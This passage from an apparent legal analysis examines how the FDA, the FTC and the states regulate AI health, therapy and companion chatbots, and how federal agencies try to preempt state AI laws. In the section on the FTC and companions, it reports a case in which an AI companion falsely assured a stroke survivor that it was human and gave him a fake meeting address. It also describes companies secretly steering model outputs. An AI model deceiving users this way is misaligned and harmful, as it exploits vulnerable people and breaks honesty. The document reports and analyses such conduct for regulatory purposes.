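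Whoop kept the feature running. Bloomberg Government's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported the refusal in August.

In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow argues that the FDA's theory is too broad. The same reasoning would make a bathroom scale a medical device, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. She also objects that the FDA did not say how many customers were monitoring hypertension. But Karow, who advises device companies, thinks Whoop damaged its own case by using the phrase "medical-grade" and by selling the blood pressure feature in its most expensive subscription, alongside features that the FDA had cleared. Her assessment seems right. The theory of inherent association would leave little of the wellness exclusion, but the evidence from Whoop's marketing fits the ordinary test of intended use.

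In July 2025 the FDA said that blood pressure estimates from a wristband were too risky for its wellness policy. It changed its position in January 2026, when new guidance listed a wristband that reports blood pressure as an example of an acceptable wellness product, provided that the maker has validated the values and does not imply a medical use.

The FDA closed the case in June 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) refers to changes in the product and its labeling and states that the FDA "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements against the modified version. The FDA does not concede in the letter that the feature is not a device, and the letter does not cover other products or later modifications. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* quotes the chief executive, Will Ahmed, calling the outcome "a major development". It was a major development commercially, but Congress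 had not changed the statute and no court had settled its meaning. A later FDA could return to the 2025 position, although a court would probably give that position less weight after two reversals.

### One model, four products

Suppose the company behind Pip, the invented chatbot, sells the same language model in four ways.

The first, Pip, is a general chatbot for drafting letters and answering questions. Some users ask it about their rashes, but the company makes no medical claims, has added no medical features and sells the app to everyone. Pip is probably not a device, because there is little evidence that the company intends it for diagnosis. That could change if the company advertised Pip with stories of customers whose cancer it had detected.

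As a sleep coach, Pip suggests a regular bedtime and records how long the user sleeps. If the company promises only better sleep, the statute excludes this function from the definition of a device. If the company adds that good sleep may help people live well with anxiety, it relies on the FDA's enforcement discretion. A promise to treat insomnia would go beyond the wellness policy and make Pip a device.

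The company also has to watch what Pip tells its users. Someone chatting about sleep may well ask how to come off sleeping pills. Under the wellness guidance, giving treatment advice can disqualify a product, just as a claim in an advertisement can. Unlike a traditional sleep tracker, a language model can give such advice unless the company prevents it.

When a doctor uses Pip, it takes a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values and lists possible diagnoses, with the guidelines and facts behind each. Pip meets the first three criteria because these inputs are medical information and the user is a professional. The fourth depends on how well the doctor can check Pip's reasoning. If Pip names a single diagnosis because the alternatives are very unlikely, the company needs the FDA to exercise enforcement discretion. If Pip also interprets the waveform from a heart monitor, or raises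 an alarm about sepsis, it is a device.

The version of Pip that reads photographs of moles uses the same underlying model as the general chatbot, but it is a device even if only dermatologists use it. It fails the first criterion because it analyzes a medical image. The FDA lists software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant among its examples of devices.

### ChatGPT Health and the force of a disclaimer

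OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, a day after the FDA reissued the two guidance documents. It is a separate area of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and wellness apps, ask about test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI says the service should support medical care, not replace it, and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also says more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health.

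The disclaimer is evidence of what OpenAI intends, but in the Whoop letter the FDA gave more weight to the product's design. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, ChatGPT Health is designed to invite questions about one person's medical condition. If it reads a user's laboratory results and tells her which drug to ask for, it is recommending treatment to a patient, and the decision support exclusion does not cover recommendations to patients.

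The comparison with Whoop is imperfect, however. A blood pressure reading has an obvious diagnostic use, but ChatGPT Health may explain a medical term, suggest questions for a doctor or plan a week of meals, and none of these needs to be a device function. The FDA would have a better case against particular functions than against the whole service. Many people seek diagnoses from ChatGPT, which would strengthen such a case but probably would not be enough on its own.

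The FDA has shown little interest in bringing such a case. Asked about AI on the day of the January guidance, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that if something simply provides information, as ChatGPT or Google does, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He said that the FDA would still guard against major safety concerns. His remark came before the launch of ChatGPT Health and describes an enforcement priority, not the limits of the statute. In September, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. That accurately describes the FDA's practice, but it does not settle whether every function of those chatbots is outside the device definition.

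A disclaimer helps a company whose marketing and design are consistent with it. It should not stop a product that the company built to diagnose people from counting as a device, though in practice such a product may stay on sale as long as the FDA chooses not to act.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might evaluate software that is already within its jurisdiction and uses generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. The FDA states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and that it does not address whether the FDA already has the legal authority for the ideas in it. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026),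 the paper does not help developers decide whether a function is a device.

The FDA suggests assessing risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. From least to most independent, software can offer information, direct the user towards an action, or act itself, with or without a clinician's supervision.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples from the FDA's paper. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although both are only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

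The substance of a chatbot's answer matters more than its wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without a word like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. A chatbot that sent every patient to the emergency room would also count as a failure, because unnecessary care does harm.

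The FDA proposes a "competency-based" approach to testing, modeled on medical education. Nobody can test a chatbot on every question patients might ask, just as medical schools do not test students on every case they might meet. The approach starts with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. Innolitics lists ten areas for them, including recognizing an emergency, staying within the product's permitted scope when a user tries to manipulate it, calculating doses correctly, and giving consistent answers when a question is rephrased. Software that carries out tasks by itself would also have to stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

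The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might test the software on old patient records, or run it on current cases without showing clinicians its answers. Actors might play patients, or clinicians might judge the software's answers in real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, but the FDA says not every product would need one. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards.

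Many of these products will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained. The FDA would evaluate the finished product as patients or doctors use it, not the foundation model alone. The device maker would bear the burden of proof and would have to handle any changes the foundation model's developer makes without warning.

The FDA suggests a voluntary master file in which a developer such as OpenAI could confidentially describe its model's architecture, training data and known failures in health care. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. Section 201(h) covers components of devices, so the FDA could have tried to claim more direct authority over models sold for medical products, but it did not do so in the paper.

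### The comments, and the first authorization

The comment period ended on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of submissions from patients, health care providers and companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before placing it on them. It also asks for objective criteria, since two companies could classify similar products differently. The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it, and considers a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment much less risky than one that recommends changing a drug today. It would replace broad tests of "competency" with tests of the specific tasks a product is meant to perform.

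Specialists disagree about how new the proposals are. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the proposed testing before sale is the familiar process of verification and validation under another name, and that it fits existing law. She is less sure about monitoring after sale, which may need new authority. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win FDA authorization, welcomes the shift towards monitoring after sale because testing before sale covers only one version of a model at one moment. But the FDA would then know less about a product when patients began using it, so the monitoring would have to find problems quickly.

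Whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device depends on what counts as one. In September 2026 a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none that used generative AI. However, Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in which a large language model performs a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a deterministic protocol, meaning fixed rules that give the same result for the same inputs. The health department may have excluded UpDoc for that reason. On either account, the FDA had not authorized a chatbot to diagnose and treat patients freely.

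Some generative products have reached patients without authorization. In the FDA's TEMPO pilot, companies collect data from real use while exempt from the review usually required before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

### Where medicine belongs to the states

The states, not the FDA, license the practice of medicine, including who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, and state boards discipline doctors who do it badly. Congress also specified that the device statute does not restrict a practitioner's authority to prescribe or use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. So the FDA can decide whether a diagnostic program may be sold and for what use, but it cannot forbid a doctor from using the program for something else.

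This division is harder to apply when software makes the medical decision. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, under a state program that lets companies test AI under relaxed state rules. Doctronic's AI system asks patients with chronic conditions questions and can renew their prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, not including drugs for pain or attention deficit disorder. Under the initial terms, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system could issue renewals without a doctor approving each one.

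Utah can relax its own licensing rules but cannot waive federal law, which requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug. Since the states decide whom to license, Utah can argue that its permission is enough. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorized it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Its sponsor evidently thought current law left some doubt about whether AI can prescribe.

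State permission alone is not enough if an AI system is a device. A system that decides whether a patient should continue taking a drug seems to be intended for treating disease, and the decision support exclusion does not cover it if no professional reviews its recommendation. The FDA's discussion paper also lists autonomous prescribing as an example of risk, which suggests that FDA staff think such a function could be a device.

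Doctronic could answer that it provides a medical service and does not sell a product. A federal court in Texas gave this argument some support in March 2025, when it struck down an FDA rule on tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, reasoning that these were professional services and not devices. But in 2016 Congress excluded certain software from the device definition, which it would not have needed to do unless other software could fall within it. The FDA therefore has the better argument about Doctronic's software, while Utah keeps control over who may practice medicine there.

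The competency approach raises the same problem, because an FDA review of a chatbot's general fitness to practice medicine would be close to a state medical board's work. A court might see such a review as an intrusion on an area that states traditionally govern, which is one of Gorsuch's signs of a major question. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion between regulators.

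According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA would adapt the methods used to assess clinicians to device law and judge each product for its intended use. This is a reasonable reply, because using an examination method from medical schools does not turn a product review into a medical license. Testing specific tasks, as the Chamber prefers, would make the FDA's position even safer, because the device statute already requires the FDA to decide whether a product works for its stated purpose.

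## Companion and therapy chatbots: the FTC, the FDA and the states

A companion chatbot talks with its user as a friend, partner or confidant, while a therapy chatbot offers help with a mental health problem. Many people use companion chatbots for help with their mental health. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

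The FDA's authority depends on whether the maker intends a product to diagnose or treat a condition, so a chatbot whose maker promises only companionship may fall outside its jurisdiction. The FTC can regulate both companion and therapy chatbots, because Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to how a business treats its customers, whatever it sells. States can use their own consumer protection laws and their power to license therapists.

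### Deception and unfairness

The FTC set out three elements of deception in a 1983 policy statement. First, a company says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead consumers. Second, the FTC judges this from the viewpoint of consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If a company aims a product at children or older people, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand what the company said or did.

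*Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* (Senators Scott and Gillibrand, 2026) describes a case that shows how the elements apply. An AI companion repeatedly assured a Mr. Wongbandue, whose ability to focus had declined after a stroke, that he was talking to a real person, and gave him a fake address where they could meet. That assurance was false and plainly material. The FTC would have an easier case if the company had aimed the companion at people like him than if it had offered it to everyone with a clear notice that it was a machine. The company would have a weak defense if it argued that no employee wrote the assurance, because deception doesn't require intent.

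The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, even if the company has said nothing false. A companion chatbot that encouraged teenagers to hide self-harm from their parents could meet this test.

Each part of the unfairness test is hard to apply to companion chatbots. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional harm alone does not ordinarily qualify, so an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot might not count, though a suicide attempt would. An adult can usually avoid harm by closing the app, but a child or a person in crisis may be less able to do so. The FTC would also have to weigh the comfort that many users get from companions as a benefit. The agency would do better to target a specific practice, such as failing to refer suicidal users to a crisis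 line, because that failure benefits almost nobody.

Neither test mentions a technology, so the FTC can apply both to AI without new legislation. The FTC (2026) announced in August that Cox Media Group and two other firms would pay a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service, "Active Listening". The FTC could have brought the same case over a service with no AI in it.

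### Whom the FTC cannot reach, and what it cannot do

Section 5 exempts common carriers, but a federal appeals court held in 2018 that the exemption covers only their common-carrier services, so the FTC could probably still regulate a companion app sold by a telephone company. Section 5 also does not cover true nonprofits, because it applies to corporations that carry on business for their own profit or their members'. So a charity could run a crisis chatbot without answering to the FTC, but a trade association that brings its members financial benefits might have to answer to it. Federal law leaves insurance largely to the states, so state regulators would mostly oversee an insurer's chatbot that explains coverage.

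The FTC enforces Section 5 after the fact, so it cannot make a company prove that a companion chatbot is safe before selling it. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation unless the company broke a specific rule or had formal notice that the agency had already found such conduct unlawful.

Congress has also objected to ambitious uses of the law. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts how the FTC proposed limits in 1978 on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programs. The Washington Post warned that the plan would make the agency "a great national nanny", and Congress cut back the FTC's powers. The resulting restrictions concern children's advertising rather than chatbots, but the FTC could face similar opposition if it tried to ban companions for children by rule.

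### The inquiry into companion chatbots

The FTC (2025) announced in September that it was ordering seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers from their chatbots. The companies were Google's parent Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners voted 3-0 to issue the orders.

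The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. It could therefore require the seven companies to answer without accusing any of them of breaking the law. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits and handle personal information from conversations. It also asked what they tell parents.

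The answers could support later cases. A company's statements to parents are evidence about deception. A company that measured harm from a feature and kept the feature would struggle to argue that injury was unlikely. Questions about children's data also bear on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a separate law that generally requires parental consent before a service collects personal information from children under 13.

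FTC staff often take years to gather the information for such a study and publish a report, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In June 2026 the report was still forthcoming. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the report could give lawmakers evidence in a debate dominated by anecdotes and that it would inform the agency's enforcement strategy, though he signaled a cautious approach at first. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers and leaves out older users, whom Scott and Gillibrand wanted the FTC to look at too.

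The FTC opened a separate investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing reports by CBS and ABC, says the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported the first formal demands. This is a law enforcement investigation, unlike the companion study, but it seems to focus more on the safety of frontier models than on companion chatbots. Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the 2025 study.

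### What the FDA asked its advisers

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices for mental health. In its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the FDA said it had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health. It had also authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI, most of them available only on prescription. Most mental health apps are marketed as wellness products that the FDA has never reviewed.

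The FDA's enforcement discretion covers, for example, an app that gives patients with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" for coping with anxiety, and one that sends reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction.

According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would deal only with devices intended for mental health conditions, not with broadly available AI tools. That excluded the chatbots most people use, but several public speakers talked about such tools anyway. Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient asked the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as medical devices because young people with chronic illnesses use them for support. That use alone would probably not make the chatbots medical devices.

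The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. The FDA then changed the scenario in stages. First, the company sells the chatbot without a prescription to people who already have a diagnosis. Next, the chatbot diagnoses and treats depression without a clinician, and then does the same for several conditions related to sadness. Finally, the FDA asked about patients aged 21 and under.

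The committee saw benefits in the prescription version, especially for people in rural areas, but wanted an emergency plan and trials with a better control group than patients on a waiting list. Its members grew more worried at each stage. A chatbot that diagnoses people would have to rule out physical illness and detect suicidal thoughts, and they thought current systems could not do this reliably. They were very uncomfortable with children using a chatbot unsupervised.

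Other speakers disagreed about the evidence. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described a randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot his team had trained on expert-written therapy dialogues, and reported strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating disorder symptoms. Brooke Trainum of the APA said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. They may disagree partly because they have different standards for good evidence. Therabot was also built for therapy, and staff monitored its messages in near real time, so the trial offers little support for unsupervised general chatbots.

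A second dispute concerned jurisdiction. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes an app called Ash for stress and relationship problems, argued that the existing wellness policy already handles low-risk products well. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She has identified a weakness in the law, since a company settles a product's intended use when designing and marketing it, but a user's condition can change within a single conversation.

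The meeting produced advice but no rule. A year later, in November 2026, GAO reported that the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care.

### State laws on therapy and companionship

States can regulate therapy services instead of the software. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) lists Illinois among the states that acted before the FDA's meeting. The Illinois law, enacted in August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

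Even a chatbot that outperformed most human therapists would violate this law. That makes the law easy to enforce, but it may harm people who cannot find a therapist. Utah's milder 2025 law allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies do with users' data.

The Illinois law exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy, so a company may avoid the law by marketing its chatbot as a companion rather than a therapist. Laws on companion chatbots partly fill that gap. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists statutes in California, New York and Connecticut. California's requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, whether or not the product promises treatment. It also lets injured users sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

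Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and narrow safeguards to bans and age checks. The patchwork objection is stronger against conflicting design rules than against a common duty to respond to suicidal users. In its proposed 2026 policy statement on AI, the FTC also challenges some state laws.

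State attorneys general can also act under general consumer laws. In October 2026, 40 of them filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, asking for protections in any sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company holds private conversations about users' mental health, and a buyer could reverse its voluntary limits on minors' access. The device definition and therapy licensing rules would have been of little help with these risks.

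### How the FDA and FTC divide the work

When a therapy chatbot is a device, the FDA and the FTC can both act on claims about it. They have divided this work by agreement since 1954. The current version, the FTC's *Memorandum of Understanding* of 1971, gives the FTC the lead on whether advertising for devices is true and the FDA the lead on labeling. Under the memorandum, the agencies should bring separate proceedings against the same company only in "highly unusual situations".

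The agreement does not transfer legal power, and either agency can end it with 30 days' notice. A later law, passed by Congress in 1976, gave the FDA some authority over advertising for restricted devices, a category the agreement does not mention.

Nutritional Outlook's *Working Together* quotes the statutory definition of labeling, which includes "written, printed or graphic matter" that is on a product or its container or that accompanies the product. The Supreme Court held in 1948 that a leaflet can accompany a product even if the seller ships it separately. A company's website can therefore look like both labeling and advertising.

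A chatbot makes this harder. Suppose a user asks Pip, the invented chatbot from earlier sections, whether it can help with panic attacks. Pip answers that its breathing exercises stop most attacks, teaches one, and recommends the paid version for more. That single reply contains a treatment (the exercise), a claim about the treatment that resembles labeling, and an advertisement (the recommendation). Pip may give the next user a different answer, so neither agency has a fixed text to review.

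The 1971 agreement requires the FTC and the FDA to consult in doubtful cases. They must do so if the same claim appears in labeling and advertising, if material could count as either, or if a device's only apparent fault is that its label lacks directions for a condition mentioned in its advertisements. These cases were meant to be exceptions, but they could include nearly every reply from a chatbot. The agreement also does not specify who is responsible for a claim that a user prompted, or for a wellness app that is not a device. The FTC would have to act alone on such an app.

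The FDA and the FTC show little sign of competing for jurisdiction, however. Nutritional Outlook describes an FDA warning letter that also asked its recipient, the supplement company Tennessee Scientific, to respond to the FTC. The agencies could do the same with a chatbot's maker. The greater danger is that both hold back, the FDA because a product looks like wellness software and the FTC because its claims concern medicine.

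### An app that "relieves depression"

Now suppose the company advertises Pip to the public with the slogan "relieves depression". Pip has no FDA authorization, and the company's only evidence for the claim is a small study without a control group. No licensed therapist takes part in the conversations.

| Authority | What it must prove | What it need not prove | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | The slogan is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them | That Pip is a device, or that anyone suffered harm | An order to stop the claim; refunds in some cases; penalties for breaking the order |
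| FDA | The company intends Pip to treat depression and lacks the required authorization | That Pip does not work | A warning letter; through the courts, seizure, an injunction or prosecution |
| Illinois licensing department | The company offers therapy in Illinois without a licensed professional | That the slogan is false | A fine of up to $10,000 per violation |

The FTC could argue that the slogan is deceptive because one uncontrolled study is inadequate support for it. A health claim implies that the company has good evidence, and the FTC generally expects randomized controlled trials. The FTC does not have to prove that Pip fails to relieve depression. For the FDA, the slogan is direct evidence of intended use. It would probably start with a warning letter. An injunction would be a more realistic threat than seizure, which is of little use against software on a server.

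If the company then ran a large, well-designed trial that showed a clear benefit, the FTC would lose most of its case, but the FDA and Illinois would not, because neither has to show the claim is false.

If the FDA authorized Pip for adults with mild depression, the FTC could still act if the company's advertising promised help with severe depression. Illinois law would still require a licensed professional. The company could argue preemption, because the federal device statute overrides some state requirements that differ from federal ones. The Supreme Court has accepted that argument more readily for high-risk devices that passed the FDA's full approval process than for devices the FDA cleared because they resembled older ones.

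The company might instead keep the software and change the slogan to "someone to talk to when you feel low". This would weaken all three authorities' cases, even though Pip would have the same conversations with the same people. The FDA could still look for evidence of intended use in Pip's design, and Illinois could argue that the conversations amount to therapy. The FTC could allege unfairness instead of deception, but it would then have to prove likely injury, which a deception claim does not require.

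### The Rytr reversal

In all these examples, a company's chatbot speaks to its own customers. The FTC had to decide a different question with Rytr, an AI writing tool whose customers could use its text to deceive other people.

In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's feature for writing testimonials and reviews produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and that the FTC considered fake reviews the feature's "likely only use". The FTC alleged that Rytr had given others the means to deceive consumers and that offering the feature was also unfair. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, both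 Republican commissioners, dissented.

On 22 December 2025, under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC set aside its final order against Rytr. The White House had told the agency in the AI Action Plan to review past orders and, where appropriate, undo those that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the first time the FTC had acted on that instruction.

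The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons. It accepts that a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive, and describes three situations in which courts or the FTC have recognized this: the supplier writes deceptive marketing material for sellers, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC found that its complaint fitted none of these. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use, or even that anyone had published a review generated by the tool.

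The unfairness claim failed for similar reasons. The FTC found that the complaint did not adequately allege that the tool was likely to injure consumers. It also pointed out that the complaint contradicted itself by calling the feature almost useless for honest purposes while describing one, a first draft that a customer could edit.

The FTC retreated from holding toolmakers responsible, but its order says it will continue to pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, and the Cox settlement came eight months later. Rytr agreed to both the original order and its removal, so no court ruled on either interpretation of the law.

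### Should the toolmaker answer for its users?

Ferguson compared Rytr to the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, whose products can also be used to write false advertisements. Most general tools have honest uses, and a company that had to prevent every dishonest use might remove useful features or monitor its customers closely. The person who posts a fake review also chooses to do so, and the FTC can pursue that person directly.

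Unlike a pencil maker, Rytr sold a feature specifically for writing reviews and had records of its use, which weakens the comparison. People who post fake reviews are often hard to find, but a company like Rytr could limit the number of reviews per account without much inconvenience to honest users. The unfairness test also covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC should not always have to wait until a fake review is published.

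Somebody who generates thousands of reviews is probably not describing personal purchases, but the 2025 FTC was right that its predecessor's complaint needed to allege that Rytr knew this or should have known it. A rule based on knowledge would spare the maker of a general model that people occasionally use to deceive, but could still reach a company that sees obvious abuse in its own records and keeps selling the feature.

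The Rytr decision is of limited help to companion companies. When a companion tells a user that it is human, the company's product misleads that person directly, without a customer in between. A company has a better argument if a user designed the character. Some Character.AI characters present themselves as psychologists or doctors, and if a user wrote the description, the company could say that it merely supplied the tool. But the company also runs the model that produces each reply, and it may have approved the character. In 2025 the FTC asked about character approval, among other things.

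## Federal agencies against state AI laws: the FTC and the FCC

More than half the states have passed some kind of AI law, but Congress has not passed a general one. Since December 2025 the White House has tried to use federal agencies to preempt some of these state laws, meaning to override them with federal law. An agency can preempt a state law only if Congress gave it the power to do so. The FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, have therefore had to look for that power in statutes Congress wrote for other purposes.

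### The order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It contains instructions for four agencies.

| Agency | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and withhold some broadband money from states that have them |
| FTC | Explain when the FTC Act preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" |
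| FCC | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws |

None of these instructions gave an agency a new power, because only Congress can do that. The Justice Department could already sue states, but it still needs a legal ground for each suit. The Commerce Department can attach a condition to a grant only if the statute authorizing the grant allows it.

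Congress had considered preempting state AI laws but had not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and in December Republicans dropped a similar measure from a defense bill. Gorsuch lists such a refusal as one sign of a major question.

In *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter to the FTC about the order, the technology policy think tank TechFreedom pointed out that the FTC's website listed only thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI, and that none seemed to have produced a decision on the merits. The FTC's earlier policy statements on deception and unfairness had summarized settled law, but there was no settled law on AI to summarize. To argue against the project, the letter also quoted a 2024 dissent in which Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had criticized agencies that "announce de facto rules through an ostensibly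 nonbinding Policy Statement".

### The FTC's argument, step by step

The order gave the FTC 90 days. The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on 1 July, almost four months late, by a vote of 2–0, and took comments until 31 July.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC reasons that by marketing AI systems as tools for solving problems, companies explicitly or implicitly claim that the systems give the best output that technology and resources allow. On this reasoning, consumers expect accuracy unless told otherwise.

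The FTC argues that a company probably deceives its customers if it steers a system towards an objective it has not disclosed to them. Its example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The FTC objects to deliberate design choices, whatever the motive, so ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models produce by mistake, do not count. A company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often they occur.

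A company that fears liability under a state's discrimination rules might adjust its model's outputs and not disclose the loss of accuracy. The FTC would not accept compliance with state law as a defense. In a passage quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane, it also asserts that a state law requiring a firm to deceive its consumers "obviously conflicts" with the purpose of Section 5 of the FTC Act. On this view, the Act impliedly preempts the state law, although the FTC concedes that the Act contains no preemption clause.

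A company can avoid the problem by disclosing that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users request and expect. The FTC would accept a clear and conspicuous notice.

At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register entry for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still described it as proposed and gave no effective date. Like other policy statements, it would not bind Colorado or a court even if finalized.

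### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's original Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, among other things. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a system applies the same rule to everyone but the rule produces worse outcomes for a group such as women or older people.

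Colorado repealed that law in 2026 and replaced it with S.B. 26-189. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that the revision made existing federal and state civil rights laws the standard for judging bias in housing, employment, lending and other important decisions. Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the disputed rules were already gone when the FTC published its proposal.

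The FTC objects to both the original law and the revised version. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC read the original law as a broad duty to avoid outputs that could lead to a disparate impact, including through a customer's own foreseeable use of them. It thinks the revised law raises similar concerns because an AI company might still be liable for discrimination by its customers.

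As the FTC describes them, neither version requires a company to produce a false output or hide anything. The FTC objects to how a nervous company might respond. Its prediction is plausible for some companies, but it is a weaker basis for preemption than a state command to deceive would be.

### Would hidden steering be deceptive?

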